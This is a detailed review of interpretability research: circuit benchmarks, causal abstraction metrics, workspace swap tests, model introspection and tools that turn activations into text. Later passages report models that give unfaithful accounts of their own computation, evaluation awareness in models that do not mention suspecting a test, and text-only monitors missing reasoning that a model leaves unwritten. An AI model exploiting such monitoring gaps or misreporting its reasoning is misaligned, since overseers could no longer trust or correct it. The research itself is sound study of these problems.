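h₁ = 3x, h₂ = 2 + x and h₃ = −x.

The output is always right, because the extra x in h₂ cancels the one in h₃. Replacing h₁ with its value from a source input also always gives the program's output for that source. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, for example, the result is 12 + 3 − 1 = 14. But replacing only h₂ changes the output from 5 to 8, so h₂ matters as well. If researchers used this network as a reference and assumed that only h₁ depends on x, they would penalise a search method for correctly reporting all three units.

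Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the parts that have no role in the program, and penalise any change in the output. In the example, this pushes h₂ and h₃ towards constant values. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output in networks trained without the extra penalty, but had little effect in networks trained with it. The full collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

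Even so, the circuits are known only in a limited sense, because setting parts outside them to zero (zero ablation) changed some outputs. Swapping activations between inputs can miss such parts. If a unit always adds 2, replacing its activation with the one from another input has no effect, but removing the unit changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely true, though they add that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

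These networks resemble ordinary ones more than compiled networks do. In the case Gupta and colleagues plotted, the first feed-forward layer's weights were distributed almost as they are in a network trained normally on the same task. When they removed the parts that an automatic circuit search rejected on 11 tasks, the resulting accuracies followed those of ordinary networks more closely than the compiled networks' accuracies did. But each network is tiny and performs only one task, so it has too few features for superposition. Gupta and colleagues also did not use the collection to evaluate sparse autoencoders.

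ACDC, which swaps activations to decide which connections to keep, performed best of the five circuit-finding methods compared on the reference networks. It was clearly better than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits found by hand, had not separated the two. ACDC was not distinguishable from the best method that estimates effects from gradients, which are the slopes that training uses to adjust weights.

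The way the networks were made may have favoured ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. The small gradients could explain why simpler gradient methods did badly. They describe their collection as a minimum standard, since a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny network will not find one in a state-of-the-art model. This argument is mostly persuasive, but a method that fails here because of small gradients might do better on other networks.

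### How well current methods find the truth

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made *MIB*, a benchmark that compares many methods on the same tasks. It uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and one reference network that they trained to contain a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

For the ordinary models, the researchers can only measure how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. They keep different shares of the connections, from 0.1% upwards, and calculate how much of the logit gap each circuit recovers. The method's score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best. For the reference network, they can check directly whether the method identifies the true connections. They use AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing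 scores about 0.5.

| Method | True connections found in the reference network (AUROC) | Distance from GPT-2 small's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate, averaged over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| One gradient estimate, with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask over connections | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, averaged over several inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
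| Swapping each connection and measuring the exact effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Even the best method ranks a false connection above a true one about a fifth of the time in a small network with a simple circuit. More surprisingly, exact swaps came closest to GPT-2's behaviour but did worse than random at finding the true connections in the reference network. Mean ablation had nearly the opposite result. This suggests that behaviour is not a good guide to the true circuit, since the two columns would otherwise roughly agree.

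But one reference network is not enough to rank the methods. Because exact swaps are slow, Mueller and colleagues ran them on fewer examples. They also note that testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together, as with backup heads. A method based on swaps did best on Gupta and colleagues' 16 networks.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held later in 2025 to improve on these results. Some teams averaged the scores from several methods, while others discarded connections whose effect was positive on some samples and negative on others. Both approaches matched or slightly improved on the best earlier distances in several ordinary models. None of the entries has a score on the reference network, so nobody knows whether they are better at finding the true circuit or only at reproducing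 behaviour.

MIB also compares methods for finding a single variable. When answering grade-school science questions, Gemma-2 2B might store the position of the right answer among the four options. Distributed alignment search reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 88% for this variable in the best layer. Choosing among ordinary neurons reached 80%, and choosing among the features of a sparse autoencoder reached 70%. For the "carry the one" variable in addition, distributed alignment search reached only 35% in Gemma and 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. Either the method missed the variable or the models add in some other way. The benchmark can't be used to determine which, because nobody designed the models' procedure for addition.

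In the competition, non-linear methods substantially raised the scores for finding variables. It is unclear whether this is progress, because flexible alignment maps can reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% even in random networks. Running the same methods on reference networks, some with the variable and some without it, would help show whether they detect the variable only where it exists.

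These benchmarks all test whether a method can locate a circuit. A method could find the right heads and still misdescribe what they do, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that benchmarks have largely neglected this explanation step. It uses Gupta and colleagues' networks to score explanations written by language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* adds reference networks because the existing collection has too few different programs to train a search method and then test it on new cases.

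### Which measures recognise a wrong explanation?

Researchers can also test whether the measure of success distinguishes a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) did this in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, using ten simulated systems that people already understand. These include a gas, predators and their prey, a compiled transformer that ranks numbers, and the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had applied standard neuroscience methods to a microprocessor and failed to recover meaningful facts about its organisation, even though they could observe everything in it.

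For each system, Méloux and colleagues wrote down a correct high-level explanation, such as the ideal gas law or the processor's instruction set, and specified by hand which low-level states correspond to it. They then made incorrect versions and tested more than thirty measures to see which gave low errors for the correct explanations and high errors for the incorrect ones. Measures that only compare outputs did badly, as did measures of what information a system contains. Measures based on interventions did best.

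However, IIA detected the incorrect explanation in only two of six controlled experiments. In these experiments, the incorrect explanation either gave the same observations as the correct one or failed only under particular interventions. IIA missed some of these mistakes partly because it checks only the final output and does not intervene on parts of the network that the explanation doesn't mention. For example, in the network for 3x + 2, the false description "h₁ is the only unit that depends on x" has a perfect IIA.

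Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that fixes both problems, the *causal abstraction error*:

CAE = (1/n) Σ D(E(νₖ), τ(M(μₖ))).

Here νₖ is the kth change to the explanation E, μₖ is the matching change to the system M, τ is the alignment map, and D is the difference between the two results. The comparison can include intermediate values. In some trials, the parts the explanation leaves out also receive random values, and the error rises if this changes the result. The measure detected the mistake in all six experiments, but in only four without the random values.

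The random values make this a stricter test than Gupta and colleagues'. Their swaps don't change the value of a unit that always adds 2, so an explanation that leaves the unit out can still pass. Giving the unit a random value changes the output, so that explanation would have an error. However, in one of the six experiments, the random values sometimes raised the error of the correct explanation, which made it harder to tell apart from the incorrect one. Méloux and colleagues also designed both the measure and the failures it has to catch, so other people's examples would be a fairer test.

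For most of the systems, about 30 interventions were enough to distinguish the correct explanation from the incorrect one. Rarer mistakes take more interventions to find. In the compiled transformer that ranks numbers, the incorrect explanation was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten numbers. The interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, at about 2.5 for each number in it. The size of the transformer made no difference, which is encouraging for finding common mistakes in large models. However, a mistake on one input in a million would take millions of random interventions to find.

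The measure also takes the alignment map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the measure alone does not rule out overly flexible maps.

### Relay or recombine?

A study of networks with a shared workspace combines most of these ideas in one check. The psychologist Bernard Baars set out *global workspace theory*, a leading theory of consciousness, in 1988. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited-capacity workspace that broadcasts it to many specialised processes.

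Engineers can build such a workspace into a network, but the trained network may not use it as the theory describes. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) considers a network with two modules. One can read who holds each object, and the other can read where each person is. The network needs both facts to answer "Where is the football?" The first module might send the holder's name, and the second might then look up that person's location in its own records. The paper calls this *recombination*, and it is what the theory requires. Alternatively, the first module's message might already contain the answer, which the second module only passes on. The paper calls this *relay*.

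In both cases, the network answers correctly and fails when researchers cut the connection. A message from another input can distinguish them, if the researchers choose that input carefully:

- In the original input, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room. Bill is in the hospital.
- In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

He and Wu insert the first module's message from the other input into the original run. If the second module does not use the message, the network still outputs "room". If the message contains a finished answer, the network outputs "kitchen". If the message identifies Bill and the second module looks Bill up in its own records, the network outputs "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs.

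An ordinary swap would change only who has the football and leave Bill in the hospital in both inputs, so relay and recombination would both predict "hospital". He and Wu therefore use only cases in which all three answers differ, and they select these using the facts in the inputs, without looking at the model's outputs.

Before being relied on, the test was tried on four small reference networks. In two of them, the part that produces the answer receives only the first module's message, so the network has to relay. In the other two, the first module sends information about the person, and the second module looks that person up. All four networks answered every question, and all did much worse without the connection. The swap gave the relay answer in all 2,048 cases from the relay networks and the recombined answer in all 2,048 cases from the others. Each of these networks does only one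 of the two computations, so the test may give less clear results on networks that do some of both.

### Four tests of one workspace

The main network, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads who holds what, another reads where people are, and the other two have no records and only compete to send messages. The network runs four rounds for each word of the answer. In each round, every module writes a message, the network uses learned weights to mix the messages into a shared workspace, and all the modules receive the mixture before the next round. The part that produces the answer cannot read the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only through what the answering module does with it. Training rewarded only correct final answers.

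He and Wu trained four such models, which answered 98% of new questions that needed both kinds of fact. They then asked four questions in turn.

Setting every workspace broadcast to zero lowered accuracy on the two-fact questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one module's records. The models then answered 21–27% of the two-fact questions correctly, whereas the best possible guesser with access only to the answering module's records would have got about half right. The models had therefore come to depend on the workspace more than their design required.

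**How the answering module uses the message.** After the swap, the models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the relay answer in 1.0%, and the original answer in 0.7%. Before the swap, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4% of cases. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing, and neither did swapping a message from the last round, which no module receives as input.

The low figure for relay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the module that sent the message had no access to the locations and could hardly have worked out the answer. He and Wu therefore trained eight more models in which one of the two modules could read both sets of records. All eight still recombined, in 97% of cases overall.

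A message might affect the output by changing which record the answering module looks up, or by changing the module's internal state directly. To find out which, He and Wu left the swapped message in place but restored the module's original queries, which determine what it looks up. This brought back the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then kept the original message and inserted only the queries that the swapped one had caused, which reproduced the effect of the swap, again in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

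Both experiments are necessary because, if a message worked only in combination with a changed query, restoring the query would undo the effect, but changing the query alone would not produce it. General disruption did not cause the result, since random changes of the same size to the queries left at least 93% of the effect intact. When the inserted queries came from an input in which a third person, Cara, had the football, the model gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, so the queries carry the identity of a particular person.

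**Can several modules use one message?** According to the theory, a broadcast reaches many processes. He and Wu trained two models in which one module sends messages to three others, which hold people's locations, colours and access rights. When a single message was swapped, all three receiving modules gave their own recombined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% without the swap. These models got all three answers right in only about 85% of ordinary cases, so 84% is nearly as high as one could expect.

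### The same parts, different computations

He and Wu also trained a model that had a workspace but barely used it. It had four modules, four rounds, competition between messages and a broadcast to every module. But one module could read all the records, and the part that produced the answer could read the workspace directly. Between them, two copies of this model answered all 8,192 test questions, half of which needed two facts.

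Setting the broadcast to zero for all the modules changed none of 2,048 outputs. Replacing it in all four rounds with a broadcast from another input also changed none. The module with the records looked up one fact after another by itself. Hiding the workspace from the part that produces the answer made the network get 405 more of the 2,048 answers wrong, so the workspace had some use, but the modules were not exchanging anything important through it. Someone who checked the design against a list of the theory's requirements would still have found a workspace, a competition and a broadcast.

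Other measurements of workspace-like behaviour have a similar gap. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) tested pretrained models for "ignition", workspace theory's prediction that information becomes widely available abruptly rather than gradually. Rahbar trained probes on every layer and measured how steeply their accuracy rose from one layer to the next. The average steepness was 130.0 in standard transformers and 68.7 in Mamba models, which have no attention. Across all the models it was 113.1, compared with 11.8 when the labels were shuffled, so the rise was not just an effect of training probes. But probe accuracy doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

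In one comparison, He and Wu trained two models with the same design and starting weights. In both, the module that sends the message can read all the records. They trained one model on ordinary examples. While training the other, they replaced the answering module's relevant records with random ones, so that only the sending module could work out the answer. Both models had the correct records during testing.

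| | Trained with random records | Trained with correct records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |
| Correct without the workspace | 45 | 121 |
| Relay answer after the swap | 511 | 0 |
| Recombined answer after the swap | 0 | 512 |

Both models answered almost every question correctly and failed without the workspace. On another set of 512 questions, an ordinary swap gave the same result for both models every time. But one model relays and the other recombines, which He and Wu confirmed by changing one module's records and checking whether the answer changed with them. The answer followed the sending module's records in the relay model and the answering module's records in the other. A statement like "networks of this design combine broadcast messages with their own knowledge" would therefore be true only of the model that recombines.

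In four more models, He and Wu randomised the records in only a quarter of the training examples that needed two facts, and this was enough to produce relay. These models gave the relay answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases, and two of them also gave the recombined answer in some of the remaining cases. Real networks may well contain such mixtures, and "the model relays" would then be a claim about how often it does so.

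### From small workspaces to large models

In AFGW, the workspace is the only route between the modules. Large models usually have other routes, so He and Wu added a second connection between the two modules with records and switched off the workspace in half of the training examples. Both of the resulting models still used the workspace. Swapping a message moved 76 and 134 outputs to the recombined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size. Setting the workspace to zero understated this use because the models had learned to cope with zeros in particular. It made them lose only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512, while replacing the broadcast with one from another input made them lose 96 and 84.

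He and Wu also tried two of the tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer. One test concerned the content of a message, and the other how the message has its effect. The model first answered a question about who owned something by giving a name. A later turn listed names with locker codes and asked for the code of the person the model had just named. He and Wu replaced the activations at that name in an early layer with those from a run in which the model had named someone else. If the model uses the inserted name to search the list, it should give that other person's code from the original list.

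The number of such answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. The swap changed 72 outputs. In 70 of these, restoring the original attention pattern in layers 20 to 27 undid the change, and inserting only the new attention pattern reproduced it. Random changes to the attention passed both checks in 2 of the 72 cases. This is evidence that the method can work in a network that nobody divided into modules and that looks up information through attention. The effect was much weaker than in AFGW, probably because the model has other ways to find the name. Ablating the keys and values at the name reduced correct answers only from 100 to 69.

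The experiment does not show that Qwen has a workspace. He and Wu knew where the message was because they had designed the task around a name in the text, and they knew what should read it. Someone who suspects a workspace inside a large model would first have to find the activations that carry the message and the parts that read them, which involves all the difficulties of probes and alignment maps. They would also need inputs for which ignoring, relaying and recombining the message give three different answers. Such inputs are easy to write for a task about footballs and kitchens, but much harder if the supposed message is something like a plan for an essay.

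AFGW's success is weak evidence about which computation a large model would learn. Its main models trained on worlds with four objects, four people and four locations, and one module read records that the other could not. Without more training, the models still gave the recombined answer 95% of the time in worlds twice as large. But a large language model has a residual stream that every layer can read and write, and its training data contains many kinds of problem. It might relay on some problems, recombine on others, and solve the rest without using anything that could reasonably be called a message.

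## When the description comes from the model itself

The quickest way to get a description of a language model's inner workings is to ask the model. Most chatbots will readily explain how they reached an answer, or describe their own "memory" or "planning module". Such a description could have at least three sources:

- Text. The training data contains many articles about AI, and far more passages in which people explain their own reasoning. The model may produce whatever such texts usually say.
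- Behaviour. The model can look back at its earlier answers in the conversation and infer a likely cause, as any reader could.
- Internal states. The activations that produced the answer may also influence the report about it.

A description based on text or behaviour may be true, but another model could have produced it just as well. One test is therefore whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does from the same evidence. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict facts about their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of an answer. They fine-tuned other models to predict the same facts about the first models' answers. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other models did.

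This suggests some access to internal states, but perhaps not much. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, point out that a model could silently work out its answer and read off the second character without knowing how it got the answer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that the models differed in major ways, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and that they needed fine-tuning to show a strong effect. In its own tests, models without fine-tuning failed to introspect.

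### Carrying the one

A well-known mismatch between a model's description of its computation and the computation itself involves addition. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 through two parallel paths. One makes a rough estimate, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "near 92". The other uses only the last digits and the memorised fact that a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

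When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features, so the model had not switched methods. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data and learned to do sums by a separate process, and nothing in training forced the explanations to match that process.

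The trace itself needs checking because it comes from a *replacement model*. Here, a transcoder with 30 million features replaces the feed-forward layers, and the attention patterns come from the original model. The *attribution graph* shows which features raise or lower the activity of others on one prompt. It is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the researchers test it by changing the features' activity in Claude.

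In one such test, the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6". This disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. The answer alone doesn't rule out carrying, since 39 + 59 is also 98 by the ordinary method. The mostly intact estimate is better evidence against it, because carrying uses the last digits to work out the tens. The account is still only approximate, since by the same logic suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

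A sharper test would replace the feature for "6 and 9" with one for "1 and 1". A model that carries would then have no 1 to carry and should output 82, while a model with two parallel paths should output 92.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The graphs don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, and they include "error nodes" for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. Some of the checks cannot fail, because the intervention method guarantees that certain features respond as the graph predicts. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

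There is fairly good evidence that the two paths exist, but weaker evidence that Claude does nothing else, because a carrying step could be hidden in the error nodes. However, the only evidence for such a step is Claude's own explanation, which it would probably have given whether or not it was true.

### Reporting a preference

Models can sometimes generate true descriptions of themselves that they could not have copied from any text. Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters with random preferences and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on the characters' behalf. For example, "Macbeth" chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always chose the condo with the higher weighted total. The training data contained 50 choices per character but did not include the weights.

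The researchers then asked each model for new choices and used them to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, where the model could not see those choices, they asked it how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The model could not guess the weights from common sense either, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
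|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The last row covers only characters whose weights the researchers left out of the further training. This training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters for whom the models had no instilled preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

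They do not claim that the models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without examining anything. In a simple case from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer prompts with randomly assigned words. When they asked what its first word would be, the model tended to name the right one, although they had never trained it on such questions. It had apparently come to associate the word with the prompt, so the word came up both when it answered the prompt and when it was asked what its answer would be.

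In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the difference inside the network. They also found that models could learn to report their preferences accurately after enough training on decisions alone. As the models learned this, the preferences seemed to move to earlier layers, perhaps because the parts that put things into words can only use what earlier layers have computed. They then estimated how much each part of the network contributed to deciding and to reporting, and found that the two patterns were more alike in models whose reports were accurate. This check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand the preference, though so far it applies only to a restricted setting.

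Even a perfectly accurate report of this kind would not describe a mechanism. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights from choices, so a weight shows how much an attribute affects the outcome, not how the network computes it. One model might multiply each attribute by its weight and add up the results, while another might use dozens of rules of thumb that lead to nearly the same choices. The same reported weights could be accurate for both. Under the grades described earlier, a report of weights is a claim about behaviour (grade 1), whereas "I carried the 1" is a claim about an intermediate step (grade 2). Accurate reports of weights are therefore little reason to trust a model's report that it has a planner.

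A network could in principle learn about its own mechanism by experimenting on itself. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) tried this with a small artificial system that doesn't use language. The system disturbed its own parts, observed the results and learned to predict the effects of disturbances it had not tried. Its average error was 0.0138, compared with 0.0740 when Tomaszewski shuffled which result belonged to which disturbance. It identified redundant parts well, but not parts that matter mainly in combination.

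### Is it really looking inward?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model must have *privileged access*, meaning that its report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second, the model must represent something about its own states, not merely use them. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

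Several apparent successes fail the first condition. In one experiment, other researchers gave models a statement that contradicted a fact they had learned in training, such as that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured from the activations which belief was stronger, sorted the results into three classes and asked each model to predict the class. Gemma-3-27B was right 48% and 42% of the time on two versions of the task. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and it was right 57% and 50% of the time. The model could therefore have done the task without access to its later activations.

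Another experiment, by Jack Lindsey in 2025, meets the first condition by design. Lindsey added a vector for some concept to Claude's activations, and Claude could sometimes tell. But Claude might only have noticed that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues tested this explanation on four open models by adding a test in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody edited the activations. The models often reported tampering here too, even with instructions to distinguish the two cases.

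These results show that the evidence for introspection is weak, but models may still be capable of it. Singh and colleagues accept that Plunkett's experiment controls well for guessing from the input. However, the model's reports might still come from stored knowledge about the character instead of from monitoring the decision as it happens.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can train another model to put the original model's activations into words, instead of asking the original model about itself. An *activation oracle* is a fine-tuned copy of the original model that answers questions about activations. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains a question and placeholder tokens, and the researchers insert the activations at the placeholders. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know.

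*Natural language autoencoders* don't need such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model together. The first copy receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, which has only the earlier layers, reads the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

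FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one, h̄ the average vector and E an average over many activations. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

However, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this score compares vectors and doesn't check the description's claims. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Such a detail can still help the second copy rebuild roughly the right vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but related claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

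The training method may also influence what the descriptions say about the model's "thoughts". Without preparation, the first copy wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained it on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The descriptions thus began as imitations of one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

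They recommend trusting themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. Both rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" in this way, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence:

- They edited a description of a half-finished couplet to say "mouse" instead of "rabbit", rebuilt the vector and used the difference to change the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme as intended.
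- They counted transcripts in which descriptions mentioned being evaluated. The share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, in seven of which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic.
- A rigged tool told Claude Opus 4.6 that the answer to a sum was 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this.

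In the last case, the description supplied a hypothesis and a different method tested it, which seems the right way to use these tools. They are less useful for a claim about the steps of a computation, such as "it carried the 1". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders describe what an activation encodes at one point and cannot reveal the algorithm a model implements.

Oracles can answer more specific questions, but they can also use details in the question to make up an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording could raise or lower their oracles' scores by 10%. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle not mentioning a concept is not good evidence that the concept is absent. The two kinds of tool also often mention different concepts. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language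 Autoencoders* (2026) found that when both were given the same activations, their answers had only a minority of concepts in common.

In December 2026, Anthropic was using tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitors on its production models, but its interpretability team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team still wants such monitors because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only the model's text may therefore miss more of what leads to its actions.

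## Choosing between a high-level account and a mechanistic one

A *high-level account* describes a model in terms like persona, plan or world model, while a *mechanistic account* describes parts of the network and their effects on one another. Suppose a company wants to know whether a language model would ever sabotage the company's code. One researcher might give the high-level answer that the model plays the part of a conscientious assistant, who wouldn't do that. Another might give a mechanistic account by tracing which features and weights produced a suspicious line of code.

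Mechanistic accounts use metaphors too. "Circuit" comes from electronics, and Lindsey and colleagues called their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku a "biology". A resistor in a radio does the same job whatever is playing, but some heads in the Mary-and-John circuit do other jobs in other sentences. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, the pseudonymous CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from the idea that training selects some circuits over others, and found that the idea's predictions varied greatly depending on how a circuit was defined. The claim "this circuit moves names" therefore needs testing just as much as the claim "the model has a planner".

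### What each kind of account delivers

| | High-level account | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | Predicts broad tendencies in many situations | Can predict exact errors, but usually for one task |
| Edits | Change a whole trait, such as flattery | Change one step, unless other paths compensate |
| Coverage | Most of what users see | A small share of behaviour |
| Cost | Little work per prediction | Often a research project per behaviour |
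| Main risk | Fitting any outcome | Leaving out parts that matter on other inputs |

Mechanistic predictions can be very exact. Gao and colleagues worked out from one circuit that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, which nobody would have guessed from its persona. But such results take a lot of work. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers took months to find the parts involved in one task. Those parts did worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly.

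A more detailed account isn't always more useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers that were trained on labelled examples and explain nothing. Using the neurons to steer the model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

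High-level descriptions can be useful even when some details are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their natural language autoencoders, which sometimes invent details, to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

### Does an Othello network have a world model?

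People who say that a network has a "world model" can mean at least three things:

- Tracked state: the activations hold the current state of some situation, and later layers use it.
- A coherent map: the network's outputs all fit one consistent picture of the world.
- A general law: the network has learned the rule behind its data and applies it to new kinds of problem.

The best-known evidence for tracked state comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc that Black placed three moves ago may now be white.

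Beckmann and Queloz describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. Li's team left one opening, and the quarter of the game tree that follows from it, out of the training data. The model almost always produced legal moves, even after that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

Li's team then trained probes to read each square from the activations. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" did badly, while non-linear ones had error rates as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked almost perfectly when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. This would explain the earlier failure, because a disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe cannot combine two facts in this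 either-or way.

Both teams also edited the activations to change the board they represent, for example by flipping a disc's colour. The network then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. This is good evidence that later layers use the represented board, so the claim about tracked state reaches grade 2, which means that the network computes the quantity named in the description and relies on it.

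Other evidence about the board is weaker. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the probes' directions in two dimensions, neighbouring squares appeared next to each other in a rough grid. But Li's team had seen a fainter, more jumbled version of this layout with random projections of the moves, so the probing method may produce some of the layout. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that they did not check whether the network uses it.

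The claim that "Othello-GPT tracks the board" is well supported for most of a game but not for the last few moves, when the network seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board. Nanda's team suggested that simpler rules of thumb may be enough by then, when few squares are left. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard found very similar board representations in larger and more recent language models, so the result isn't limited to one small network.

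### Good predictions without a coherent map

A network can track a state on most inputs without having a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested for such a map using two criteria. If two routes lead to the same street corner, the network should allow the same onward routes after either one. If they lead to different corners, the network should distinguish them.

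Vafa's team applied these tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks nearly always gave a legal next turn, but they often treated the same corner inconsistently. The street map that the team reconstructed from what the outputs implied contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. Forcing the networks to take small detours made many more of their routes fail.

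High accuracy on single steps can hide such problems. If each turn is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a 60-turn route is entirely right only about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Vafa's team also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games did very well, but the one trained on championship games did much worse. This complicates another of Li's findings, that changing distant squares affected the chosen move in the championship version, while in the random version only the squares that made the move legal had much effect. Beckmann and Queloz see the wider pattern as a sign that the network understands how the squares on the board relate to each other. The pattern could also come from imitating strong players, who seldom make most of the legal moves, and a network could learn to do that without a coherent representation of the rules.

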